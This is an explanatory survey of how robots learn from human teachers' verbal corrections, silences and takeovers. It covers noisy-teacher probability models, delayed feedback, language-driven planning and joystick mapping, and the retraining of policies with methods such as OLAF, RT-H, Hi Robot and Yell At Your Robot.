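Silence is better evidence of what a teacher permits than of what she wants. If the robot packs the sponge before the pen and she doesn't object, she probably doesn't require the pen to go in first, but that doesn't mean she wants the sponge first. Silence can therefore help a robot learn which parts of the order it can change, which a teacher may never think to mention.

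Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, built a training method on this weaker reading of silence. They assume that the expert considers some range of behaviour good enough and takes over when the robot leaves it. The method labels the last stretch of the robot's actions before a takeover as bad, and its other actions as good enough. It also trains the robot to copy what the expert does after taking over.

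One test of the method used a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the expert's own driving, stopped colliding after 223 samples of expert control, while the new method needed 311. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, because most of its training data showed an expert swerving away from trouble. The new method's car, which also learned from the expert's silence, drove much more smoothly. In simulation, the new method needed the fewest samples, and the expert's standards mattered, since stepping in too readily wasted effort and hardly ever stepping in taught the car little.

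Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula treats some silences as stronger evidence than others. A person would probably let the robot hit the plastic jar, so the robot learns little from her silence about it, but her silence about the glass jar suggests that she expected the robot to miss it. Their system learns the robot's policy together with a model of what the person expects the robot to do. A real arm trained this way learned to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, succeeding 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. Methods without the formula made little progress. In a study with ten people, the formula also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. However, it assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

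### Teachers who miss mistakes or object to the wrong action

In 2021, Appelgren and Lascarides simulated a teacher who sometimes said nothing after an action that broke a rule. She also sometimes corrected an action that broke no rule, as a person might after noticing an earlier mistake too late.

To cope with her, the learner separates two facts that it had previously treated as one. It observes that the teacher uttered a correction right after the action. Whether the correction fits that action is something it now has to infer. Suppose it believes that she speaks 90 per cent of the time when a correction is due and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. In the tower example, the probability of red-needs-blue after the correction is then:

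P(R1 | correction) = (0.9 × 0.0722 + 0.05 × 0.0278) / (0.9 × 0.0740 + 0.05 × 0.9260) = 0.0664 / 0.1129 ≈ 0.59

With a perfect teacher, the probability was 0.98. The drop is large because corrections are seldom due. In 1,000 such moves, the teacher should give this correction 74 times and gives it in about 67 of those cases. She also gives it about 46 times in the other 926 moves, so roughly four in ten of her corrections don't fit the action they follow. If she wrongly gave the correction in 10 per cent of those 926 moves instead of 5, the probability would be 0.43, and the learner would need more evidence before adopting the rule.

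The same faults hardly affect what the learner can infer from silence:

P(R1 | silence) = (0.1 × 0.0722 + 0.95 × 0.0278) / (0.1 × 0.0740 + 0.95 × 0.9260) ≈ 0.04

Silence would be much weaker evidence if the teacher were inattentive. If she missed half of the mistakes, the probability would fall only from 0.10 to 0.07, whereas with a perfect teacher it was 0.03.

The figure of 0.59 is probably too low for a teacher who is merely late. In the learner's model, a correction that doesn't fit the last action is no evidence about the goal. But a late correction is still true, so at least one of the two rules must be in the goal. The probability that at least one of them is in the goal and no correction is due is 0.19 − 0.0740 = 0.1160. Putting that in place of 0.9260 gives 0.0664 / (0.0666 + 0.0058) ≈ 0.92. A learner that could assume its teacher was sometimes late but never wrong would lose little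 of the correction's information about the rules.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this learner with one that trusted the teacher completely, again on 50 goals with 50 sets of blocks for each. In one series, the teacher missed 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of indirect violations, in which the tower still looks legal but the learner can no longer finish it. In another, she made spurious corrections for direct violations and also missed real ones, each at a rate of 0, 10 or 25 per cent.

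When the teacher missed indirect violations, both learners still learned, though more slowly. They made more mistakes overall than learners with a perfect teacher, but by the end they were making new ones at about the same rate. Trusting the teacher did no harm here, because everything the teacher did say was correct.

Missed and spurious direct corrections did far more damage. The trusting learner sometimes failed to learn the task at all and ended up acting almost at random. The cautious learner also made more mistakes than it would have with a perfect teacher, but it rarely failed so badly. However, the researchers told it exactly how often the teacher erred, which a robot in a home wouldn't know. The cautious learner also needs more computation. In the tower example, it has to consider 16 possible combinations of facts after a correction, instead of the four that would remain if the teacher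 were perfect.

### Feedback depends on what the teacher expects

An attentive teacher may let a mistake pass because the robot is doing better than before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route, and people rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

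| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and scolded the dog when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner now does

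The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers comment less and less on what the learner reliably gets right.

These were ratings, not spoken corrections, but the same habit would make old silences misleading. A teacher who is glad that the robot got the pen into the bag may not mention that the tape holder should have gone first. When she does mention it a week later, her expectations may have risen while her goal stayed the same. A robot that had recorded her earlier silence as approval would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind.

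### Matching a late remark to an earlier moment

People need time to react to an event, and MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay before their feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time it received feedback. Their trainer pressed buttons on a game controller, and a spoken sentence presumably takes longer.

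The simplest remedy is to apply feedback to what the robot was doing a fixed time earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, applies it to the decision made six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used the same algorithm and found that a delay of just over one second worked, and *Yell At Your Robot* uses two seconds for its bag-packing robot.

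An older system called TAMER spreads the feedback over the decisions made in a window of time before it. If the spread is even and the window runs from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the feedback, about 18 decisions each get an equal share. The decision the trainer meant is then likely to get some of the feedback, but most of it goes to the decisions around it.

COACH can also use eligibility traces, which give each earlier decision a smaller share of the feedback than the one after it. If the share shrinks by 5 per cent per step, it halves in a little under half a second, but at 0.01 per cent per step, it takes nearly four minutes. The trainer chose between these two rates by pressing different buttons, with the slower rate used to praise a whole sequence of actions. A verbal correction might convey the same choice, since "not that one" refers to a moment and "you've been doing this in the wrong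 order" to a longer stretch.

A teacher's delay can also vary from one mistake to the next. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw this in experts supervising a simulated car. The experts sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also asked them to tolerate more as the car improved. With these delays, Spencer and colleagues' method produced a car that ended every run on a busy highway by crashing or leaving the road, because it had learned to treat dangerous driving as good enough. The method did better at a roundabout, so late takeovers don't always make it fail.

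Zhu and colleagues address this by asking the expert afterwards how late she was, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash she could no longer prevent. Their method uses her answer to help work out which actions before the takeover were to blame. On the highway, 34 per cent of its runs ended early, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Most people could answer such a question, but being asked it after every correction would be tiresome.

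The words of a correction can also help show which action it refers to. If a robot reaches for the pen and then lifts the closed bag a second later, "Open the bag first" fits the reach better than the lift. Appelgren and Lascarides' learner checks whether a correction fits the last action but doesn't search for an earlier action that it would fit better. Such a search would need a record of the scene as well as of the actions. *Voice Agents* (2026) warns that things can move between an instruction and the robot's response, so "the one on the left" may no longer refer to the object the speaker meant.

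Even a teacher who reacts instantly can respond only to mistakes she can see, and these may have an earlier cause. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examined whether software agents could trace a robot's failure to the step that caused it. In one case, the robot missed because it had misjudged the position of a wrench's ring before moving. With a record of every movement, the agents reached a success rate of 45 per cent on the tool-hanging task. With a record of the outcome of each meaningful step, including what the robot had perceived, they reached 90 per cent. A teacher watching the same miss would probably have said "no, further left", which corrects the movement but not the misjudgement.

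## How does a robot change its plan or movement when it is corrected?

When a teacher says "no, further left", the robot can move further left without learning anything or inferring her reason. But it does have to turn her words into something its controller already uses. Depending on the robot, that might be the objective its planner optimises, how it interprets joystick movements, the instruction its policy follows or the commands sent to its motors. Engineers choose this in advance, and their choice limits how much of the teacher's intent can affect what the robot does. They also have to decide how long a correction should apply, which her words seldom make clear.

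### New costs for the planner

Some robots choose a path by minimising a quantity such as the distance to the goal plus penalties for collisions and strained joints. A bystander can often see the way round an obstacle at once, but a robot that looks only a short way ahead can get stuck, because that route may first take it further from its goal.

Broad, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, let people correct a robot's planner by speaking. Their system matched each sentence to constraints that engineers had designed by hand, so it could respond only to the kinds of correction the engineers had anticipated.

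Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, replaced the hand-designed set with a neural network. From the sentence and an image of the scene, the network produces a cost map, which gives every position a cost, and a mask, which marks the positions where the map applies. The planner then minimises:

cost = task cost + base cost + (cost map × mask)

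The task cost draws the robot towards its goal, and the base cost keeps it away from collisions and the limits of its joints.

The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. "Go slower" or "stay away from the bottle" produces a mask that covers every position, and the planner keeps the correction as a permanent constraint. "Go to the left of the bottle" produces a mask that covers only a path to that spot. The planner treats the spot as an intermediate goal and switches off the task cost until the robot is close enough to it. In both cases, the method assumes that the teacher is keeping the original goal and adding to it.

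In simulation, the planner failed on 6.4 per cent of problems. With one correction, it solved 81 per cent of these, and a second raised the figure to 93 per cent. When the robot had only a sentence saying where to go, without the goal's coordinates, it solved 29 per cent of the same hard problems. Corrections probably worked better because the robot already knew the goal and needed only the detour.

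The robot carried out some sentences much more reliably than others. In tests where the sentence was its only guide, changes of speed always worked and "stay away" worked 95 per cent of the time. But the robot reached a spot to the left of an object in only 45 per cent of trials, and in 12 per cent when the path was long. If the scene contained two identical objects, the network drew a path to each.

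Even a successful correction may reveal little about the teacher's reason for it. In one demonstration, the robot's path took it dangerously close to some glass containers, and a person told it to go past a can of Spam instead. The robot kept clear of the glass, but its planning costs included nothing about glass being fragile. If someone moved the can, the same instruction could send the robot into the containers. "Stay away from the glass" would have expressed more of what the person wanted.

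The correction "Open the bag first" would work less well. The network's maps cover positions and speeds, so the planner could send the gripper to the mouth of the bag, but the maps can't represent whether the bag is open.

More recent systems use a large language model to interpret corrections. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, which adjusts a robot's movements while it is physically helping someone, for example by scratching an itch. The robot starts with a planned path, stored as a list of points, each with a time, position, speed and force. The language model receives information about which part of the person's body is nearest to each point, and it converts the person's words into changes to the path. "Go slower" halves the speed unless the person says how much slower, and no single change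 can exceed a factor of three.

A correction can also apply to one part of the body and fade with distance d from it:

multiplier = 1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here k is the change at the body part itself, and σ is 7 centimetres. The formula is an explicit guess at what people mean by "around". If someone says "press harder around my wrist" and k is 2, the force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61 per cent 7 centimetres away, and rises by 14 per cent 14 centimetres away.

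BRIDGE can also ask for clarification. If the person says "this doesn't feel good", the robot leaves the path unchanged, asks an open question, and keeps asking until the request is clear. The language model also receives the previous exchange, so it can interpret "a little bit more" and "undo that". In a study with 18 older adults and three assistive tasks, participants changed the robot's position, speed and force by voice. They rated BRIDGE as more interactive and transparent than a version that made changes without replying. Those ratings don't measure how often the robot changed what the person meant it to change.

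BRIDGE assumes that the planned path is roughly what the person wants. Her corrections can move the path, speed it up or soften it, but they can't add a step.

### A new meaning for the joystick

A robot arm can move in three directions and rotate in three more ways, but a joystick on a wheelchair typically has two axes. LILAC, the system in *No, to the Right*, uses the person's words to decide which arm movements those two axes produce:

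arm movement = B × joystick position

B is a grid of numbers with six rows and two columns. A small neural network computes it from the person's latest sentence and, where relevant, the positions of the objects. After the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down brings the gripper towards the book. If the book later reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person can say "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the joystick left then tilts the gripper.

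In this arrangement, the person specifies the kind of movement in words and its size by hand, so the robot never has to work out how much "a little bit" is. Each correction goes on top of a stack, and the person presses a button to remove the latest one when she judges that the robot has dealt with it.

LILAC uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to identify which corrections depend on the scene. LILAC's network uses the positions of the objects for "towards the blue marker" but not for "to the left". It can therefore learn "to the left" from a single example instead of several from different scenes. The system needed only 50 demonstrations of five tasks, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record.

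The researchers tested LILAC with 12 university students, four of whom had operated a robot before. Each student tried three of the five tasks with three systems: LILAC, the same kind of joystick control without corrections, and a policy that followed the instruction by itself. *No, to the Right* reports that LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its advantage was statistically significant for grasping the object, carrying it and completing the task, but not for reaching the object. The students also significantly preferred LILAC on six of seven survey measures.

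In one attempt to water a plant, the policy acting alone knocked over the cup. Using the joystick without corrections, the person got the gripper to the cup but couldn't control it precisely enough to grasp it. With LILAC, one correction helped the person grasp the cup and a second helped line it up for pouring.

Some participants soon abandoned the original instruction and did most of the task in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time. This affects what we can infer about their intent, because when a person says "left", "down" and "tilt" throughout a task, she is steering the robot, and we can no longer assume from her words that it has just done something wrong.

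LILAC also interprets each sentence without reference to the previous one, so it can't handle corrections like "no, the other way". The word "rotate" was ambiguous because some people meant a rotation from their own point of view and others meant one from the robot's. Newer shared-control systems combine a person's steering with a vision-language-action model (VLA), but Kwon and colleagues point out that they still need a person to take part in every attempt.

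### A new instruction

The most direct way to correct a policy that already follows verbal instructions is to give it a new one. In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that takes in camera images and the current instruction five times a second and outputs the next small movement. A new instruction replaces the old one while the robot is still moving.

The researchers' robot pushed eight plastic blocks around a board. To collect training data, operators steered four such robots for 2,700 hours without following a fixed list of tasks. Annotators then watched the recordings, picked out short stretches of behaviour and described each one as a command, such as "nudge the yellow heart a bit right". The researchers trained the policy on about 300,000 of these stretches and tested it on 20 random commands, ten times each. From these tests, they estimated a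 success rate of 93.5 per cent over the 87,000 different commands in the data.

In another test, people tried to guide the robot to arrangements that took several minutes, such as a smiley face. When the operator could speak at any time, the robot reached the goal in 85 per cent of 60 attempts. When the operator had to choose all the commands beforehand, the success rate was 25 per cent. The margins of error were wide, at 16 and 19 percentage points, but the 60-point gap is larger than their sum.

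Blocks pushed at a single point slide unpredictably, and only an operator who could still speak could respond to where they ended up. Live guidance didn't give the robot a better idea of the goal, since the robot didn't know the goal in either condition, though the operator always did. Operators also gave more commands when they could speak at any time, 15 on average compared with 6.5.

The method assumes that the teacher's latest sentence is everything she wants. If she interrupts with "move the block away from the edge", the robot has no earlier task to return to, so she has to say what comes next. A robot of this kind that knew how to open bags could respond to "open the bag first" by opening the bag, but the word "first" would have no effect because the robot would no longer have an instruction about the pen.

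A robot with a high-level and a low-level policy can change its current step while keeping the same task. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the teacher's sentence replaces the high-level policy's next output. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the sentence to the high-level policy to interpret. This policy normally chooses a step once a second, but it runs immediately when someone speaks. It also receives the camera images, so the person doesn't have to name a step. When a robot clearing a table picked up a bowl and the user said "that's not trash", the policy chose to put the bowl back down. Once the robot has dealt with an interjection, the user can signal it to return to its earlier command.

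To teach the high-level policy what such remarks mean, the researchers cut demonstrations into steps of one to three seconds, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". They then used another model, trained on images and text, to generate what a person might have said to prompt each step. They trained the policy to predict the step from the generated remark and the scene. In terms of Bayes' rule, the policy's estimate of what people would say given a particular intent came largely from the other model's output rather than from recordings of people correcting robots.

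Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each chosen step fitted the user's request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot scored more than 40 per cent higher than a version in which GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, chose the steps. Once the robot began handling objects, GPT-4o often chose steps that didn't fit the situation, such as picking something up when the gripper was already full. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so newer ones would probably do better.

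Training Hi Robot on the imagined remarks made a large difference. A version trained without them ignored corrections such as "this is not trash" and added pickles to sandwiches for people who had asked for none. A VLA with no high-level policy didn't react to feedback at all. When an expert chose the steps, the low-level policy carried them out almost perfectly, so most of Hi Robot's remaining failures came from choosing the wrong step. However, the evaluator had to infer intent and might have understood a request differently from the person who made it.

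Newer robots can switch tasks in mid-movement quite reliably. *VITA-E* (2025) reports that its robot stopped at every spoken emergency command and switched tasks in 93.3 per cent of trials. In the failures, the model misclassified the new instruction as conversation, so the robot gave a spoken answer and continued with the old task. The model from Ai and colleagues takes the task and the step as separate inputs, so a person can change the step without erasing the task.

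### A new place in the list of steps

The correction "Open the bag first" specifies a step and when to do it. To use both, a robot needs a list of planned steps that it can rearrange.

Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues built a system that lets people correct mistakes in their own instructions, either while giving them or after the robot has started to act on them. They demonstrated it on fetching an object and assembling a meal. According to *Knowing When to Yield*, they left open what a robot should do when a correction is invalid or when it isn't clear what response the person wants.

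*CIRRA* (2026) describes household robots that revise their list of steps when they receive a new instruction in the middle of a task. Each entry in the list records a skill, an object and a place, and whether the step is pending, active or done. The robot changes the list to fit the new request and leaves unaffected steps as they were. For example, if the active step were "put the pen in the bag", such a robot could insert "open the bag" before it and then continue with the pen, the tape holder and the sponge.

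Each entry also records when the robot may interrupt the step. Some steps can stop at any moment, some only at a predefined safe point, and some have to finish. A robot pouring hot water, for example, might have to set the kettle down before responding to "get the cups first". The teacher could easily mistake the delay for a failure to understand and repeat the request. A robot that counts corrections would then count the same request twice.

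A list of subgoals records each step and its position, but not the reason for it. If the bag has sagged shut, the robot inserts the same "open the bag" entry whether the step is a recovery or a regular part of the task. This doesn't affect what the robot does next, but it would matter if the robot saved the list to use again later.

Systems that act immediately on corrections also tend to accept them without checking whether they are true. *Knowing When to Yield* criticises earlier work for this and adds a check on factual claims. If the teacher says "the bag is still closed" but the camera shows it open, the robot doesn't have to replan.

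### A push added to the movement

A VLA can go for the right object, in the right order, and still close its gripper a few centimetres too high. Repeating the instruction won't help, because the robot is already following it. For mistakes like this, Kwon and colleagues developed CorrectVLA, which leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a short bias to its movements:

corrected action = policy's action + bias

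A person watches one failed attempt and then writes one sentence about it. A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts each clause of the sentence into four items:

(dimension, direction, size, time window)

The dimension is one of three axes, one of three rotations or the gripper. The direction is plus or minus, and the size is "slightly", "more" or "much". For the sentence "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", the dimension is z (the vertical axis), the direction is −1, the size is "more" and the time window is 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. For "more", the language model picks a value between 0.5 and 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows.

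Suppose it picks 0.6. The bias is zero at 1.0 seconds, reaches −0.6, and returns to zero at 2.0 seconds. If it peaks at 1.5 seconds and the policy outputs a downward movement of 0.2 at that moment, the robot moves down by 0.8. Outside this window, the policy alone determines the robot's movement.

These corrections are all retrospective. Kwon and colleagues wrote them themselves, so we don't know how well other people's corrections would work. The robot replays the same bias on later attempts and learns nothing from it. Replaying the bias works only if the policy already has the right target and plan and makes a similar mistake at a similar time in each attempt.

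The first condition often fails, as the 133 failing instruction-model pairs show when split between the two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5:

| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | What a correction would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task | 47% | 50% | The right target |
| Picks the wrong object | 25% | 22% | The right target |
| Misjudges the movement | 23% | 22% | A direction, a size and a time |
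| Abandons a later step | 5% | 7% | The next step |

The two models failed in nearly the same proportions, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern holds across designs. But both models had trained on the same 40 tasks, which could explain some of the similarity. CorrectVLA can address only the failures in the third row, and more than 70 per cent of the failures are in the other rows.

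In simulation, the researchers replayed corrections on attempts that π0.5 had failed. On tasks the model had trained on, 65 of 139 failed attempts then succeeded, which raised its success rate from 93.1 to 96.3 per cent. On other tasks, 33 of 328 succeeded, and the rate rose from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent. The failure totals include many attempts for which nobody had written a correction. However, some of the new successes might have happened on a second try without a correction, and the researchers didn't test how many.

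The results were better on a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, which made its grasps miss. With familiar objects, one sentence of correction for each failing run of ten trials raised success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The sentences took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Corrections didn't help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, where all 30 trials failed with or without them.

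Replaying a correction can also lower a robot's success rate. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, and it succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without help. A person corrected a problem in one attempt with "forward a little, down a little", applied for a fifth of a second. When the researchers replayed this correction on all 50 attempts, including those that didn't need it, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes, so the success rate fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

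When GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote the corrections itself, the robot recovered from none of the failures in up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people contribute a good sense of how far the robot missed and when. They also cite early tests in which GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, controlled a robot directly. It understood the tasks well but made errors in lift height, approach angle and timing. For now, people may have more to add about how the robot should move than about what the task means, at least when the instruction makes the task clear.

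A movement correction can help a robot reach a subgoal that its policy already has. In one simulated task, the π0.5 policy got stuck while putting a black bowl in the top drawer. A downward push in the first half-second prevented this, and the policy finished the task without further help. The push didn't need to convey anything about the bowl or the drawer because the instruction had already supplied that information.

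"Open the bag first" is different because it only supplies a missing subgoal. No combination of axis, direction, size and time can express that the bag should be open before the pen goes in. The gripper is the closest match to "open" among CorrectVLA's seven dimensions, so a system that had to convert the sentence might open the gripper and drop the pen. A robot that can only adjust its movements could not act on what the teacher meant, even if she repeated or reworded the correction.

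## How are corrections used to retrain a policy?

A robot that obeys "open the bag first" without learning from it will reach for the pen too early again. To prevent that, engineers can train its policy on the correction. Behaviour cloning needs examples that pair what the robot saw with what it should have done. A correction supplies only a sentence, so someone has to convert it into the action the robot should have taken.

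One option is to relabel the movements by working out how the arm should have moved and recording that instead. Another is to relabel the step with what the high-level policy should have chosen. If the robot reached for the pen while the bag was closed, the first method might pair the camera image with a two-centimetre shift of the gripper towards the bag, while the second would pair it with "open the bag". Either label might help the robot pack better, but the teacher would recognise only "open the bag" as something she had in mind.

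### New movements for the moments before a mistake

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called OLAF that relabels movements. In one example, a robot has to put tomato sauce in a basket but heads to the right. The user presses a stop button and tells it to move left to pick up the sauce. Users typed their corrections in the experiments, though the researchers intend the system for speech.

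People usually take one or two seconds to notice a mistake and stop the robot. OLAF therefore assumes that the robot went wrong in a short stretch just before the stop, and it changes only that part of the recording:

1. GPT-4, a large language model, receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, along with the task, the user's sentence and a list of candidate movements. Each candidate changes one thing, such as the gripper's position along one axis.
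2. GPT-4 picks the candidate that best fits the sentence.
3. OLAF adds that candidate to every movement the robot made during the stretch.
4. The policy trains by behaviour cloning on the edited recordings and the original demonstrations together.

The policy learns to associate the new movement with images in which the sauce is on the left, not with every image of the sauce. With enough examples, it can therefore learn to move towards the sauce wherever it is.

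In another example, the robot has to pick up a square nut and put it on a rod, and the user says "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The gripper is 32 units from the nut front to back, 10 side to side and 7 vertically. The natural choice is the candidate that moves the gripper 20 units back towards the nut. But GPT-4 could have chosen it from the positions and the task, without the user's sentence.

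Liu and colleagues tested how much the verbal correction adds. They trained policies for four simulated tasks on 50 demonstrations and 100 of the robot's own attempts. The baseline policy copied those attempts, including the mistakes. In one version of OLAF, GPT-4 chose movements without seeing the correction. In the others, it saw either a short correction, such as "Move closer to the cup", or a long one that added a direction.

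| Task | Unedited attempts | No sentence | Short correction | Long correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Square nut | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 63.8% |

With long corrections, OLAF raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points. More than half of that gain came without the user's words, though the user still helped by stopping the robot, which narrowed down where the mistake was. The words in short corrections added only 2 points, probably because GPT-4 could already infer the target from the task. The words in long corrections added about 8, so the most useful words described the movement. A newer language model would probably benefit less from help with directions.

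Liu and colleagues also tested OLAF on a real arm, where a person stopped the robot and then took over the controls. Relabelling raised the success rate from 35 to 74 per cent on one task and from 53 to 71 per cent on another, over 34 attempts at each. Without relabelling, a policy trained on a recording in which the robot dropped an object could learn to drop it again. OLAF replaced the movement that caused the drop, so the policy could learn to avoid the mistake instead of only recovering from it. This is closer to what a teacher wants, since she wants the recovery only because the robot made a mistake.

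A simpler way to get much of this benefit is to give the moments before a takeover little weight in training. When Liu and colleagues added OLAF to a method that already did this, success in simulation rose by less than 2 points on every task. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) re-implemented OLAF for a recent VLA and found that it generally did worse than HG-DAgger, which trains on the movements of a person who takes over. They attribute this to inaccurate movement choices by the relabelling model.

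### New descriptions of the movement

A language model doesn't have to choose the movement if the policy can already turn a rough description into a precise one. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, built a policy that works in two stages. It first uses the camera image and the task to predict a phrase such as "move arm forward". Then it uses the image, the task and the phrase to predict the movement itself:

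π(movement, phrase | image, task) = π_h(phrase | image, task) × π_l(movement | image, task, phrase)

Here π_h is the part that chooses the phrase and π_l the part that chooses the movement, though a single network does both jobs.

The policy trained on 100,000 demonstrations. Software labelled them by checking which way the arm was mainly moving at each moment, which produced more than 2,500 different phrases. Belkhale and colleagues had found that people often misjudged the direction because of the camera angle, or misplaced the boundary between two movements. A teacher correcting a robot from across a table could make the same errors.

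To correct the robot, a person presses a key and enters a new phrase, which goes straight to the second stage. The same phrase can produce different movements in different scenes, so the person only has to get the general direction right. Given "move arm left", the robot brings an oatmeal packet to a point just above a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another.

The robot saves each correction phrase with the matching image if the attempt eventually succeeds. The first stage then learns to predict the person's phrase, while the second stage trains only on the original demonstrations. The project page for *RT-H* shows a robot whose arm comes down too low to grasp the lid of a jar. People told it to move its arm up before it hit the jar, and after training on such corrections it was better at opening the jar.

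Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected attempts for each of eight kitchen tasks. Training on them raised their model's average success rate from 40 to 63 per cent, over ten trials per task. For comparison, they used remote control to correct RT-2, an earlier model that predicts movements directly from the instruction. Training on the same number of corrected attempts lowered its success rate from 25 to 13 per cent. They suspect there was too little data, that one round of correction was not enough, and that the remote-controlled movements were too unlike those the model had trained on.

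RT-2 was a weaker policy to begin with, so another of their comparisons is more informative. They also trained RT-H on both the phrases in the same corrections and the movements the robot made in response. This improved it by only 9 points, compared with 23 when they trained it on the phrases alone. The robot had generated those movements itself, and they weren't always good. In the jar-closing task, for example, it had moved very little after grasping the lid, and after retraining the policy produced almost no movement at that point. With this little data, it seems safer to retrain only on the phrases.

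The phrases still don't represent what the person is trying to achieve. After training, the robot often grasped the oatmeal packet but then got stuck predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the phrase was slightly too common in the corrections. A robot tracking the subgoal "the packet is in the gripper" could have detected that it had reached the subgoal and moved on.

### New steps for the high-level policy

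*Yell At Your Robot* trains on corrections of the step. Shi and colleagues point out that RT-H accepts only a fixed set of spatial movements, whereas their robot can respond to "use the sponge to open the bag wider". To respond to such sentences, its low-level policy needed demonstrations labelled with widely varied sentences.

Operators spoke the labels aloud during recording. Speech recognition software transcribed their speech, and the system matched the transcript to the recording. Operators also pressed one foot pedal when naming a new step and another when correcting a mistake. The researchers could then delete the stretch just before each correction, which probably contained the mistake, and keep the recovery.

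The pedals therefore recorded which sentences named recoveries, but Shi and colleagues used this information only to filter the data, and the high-level policy never learned which sentences these were. In a test of a single policy with no separate high level, filtering raised success at packing one item from 10 to 25 per cent, a difference of three successes in 20 trials. Success at packing two items fell slightly.

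Robots don't always make the same mistakes as their operators. The researchers therefore watched early versions of the robot at work, and when an operator wished she could tell it to adjust something, they recorded a demonstration of that adjustment. The bag-packing data eventually contained 1,170 recordings, divided into about 41,500 segments labelled with 1,054 different sentences.

Once the robot is working by itself, its high-level policy chooses a sentence every four seconds from the ones it knows. It bases the choice on up to four images per camera, taken a second apart. To intervene, a person says "stop" and then gives a correction, which overrides the high-level policy's sentence. The system saves the correction with the matching images, including those from two seconds before the person spoke.

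The researchers then fine-tune the high-level policy on these new pairs together with the original data. The low-level policy stays frozen, so nobody has to demonstrate movements at this stage. This is a version of HG-DAgger in which the expert takes over choosing the sentence instead of controlling the robot directly. After three rounds, the bag-packing task had 2,028 correction segments, about 5 per cent of the number of segments in the original data. The other tasks had around 300 each.

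In this system, the correction "open the bag first" would become a training example that pairs the sentence "open the bag" with images of a gripper approaching a pen while the bag is still closed. The example omits the word "first", but the images preserve part of its meaning, so the policy can learn to open the bag when it is closed and the pen is outside it. This works only if the recent images show which steps the robot has already done. A robot that has to salt a soup exactly once could not tell from a few seconds of images whether it had already added the salt.

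### What happened to the success rates

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on three tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The tasks were to pack three items into a Ziploc bag, scoop three ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and wipe 12 gummy bears off a plate. The people who corrected the robot had no background in computer science or robotics.

Each task had several stages, and the researchers report each task's gains as a range across them. The last two columns of this table add that range to the rate before correction.

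| Result | Before correction | With a person correcting | Alone, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed all three items | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| Bagged all three ingredients | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Gummy bears wiped off | 60% | 75–85% | 75–85% |

After fine-tuning, the robot kept much of the benefit of live correction with nobody there to help. Shi and colleagues report on the project page that fine-tuning produced an average gain of 20 per cent per stage. The individual rates are imprecise, since a robot that succeeds nine times in 20 could plausibly have a true success rate between about 26 and 66 per cent. But performance improved on all three tasks, and success at packing different numbers of items rose over successive rounds of correction.

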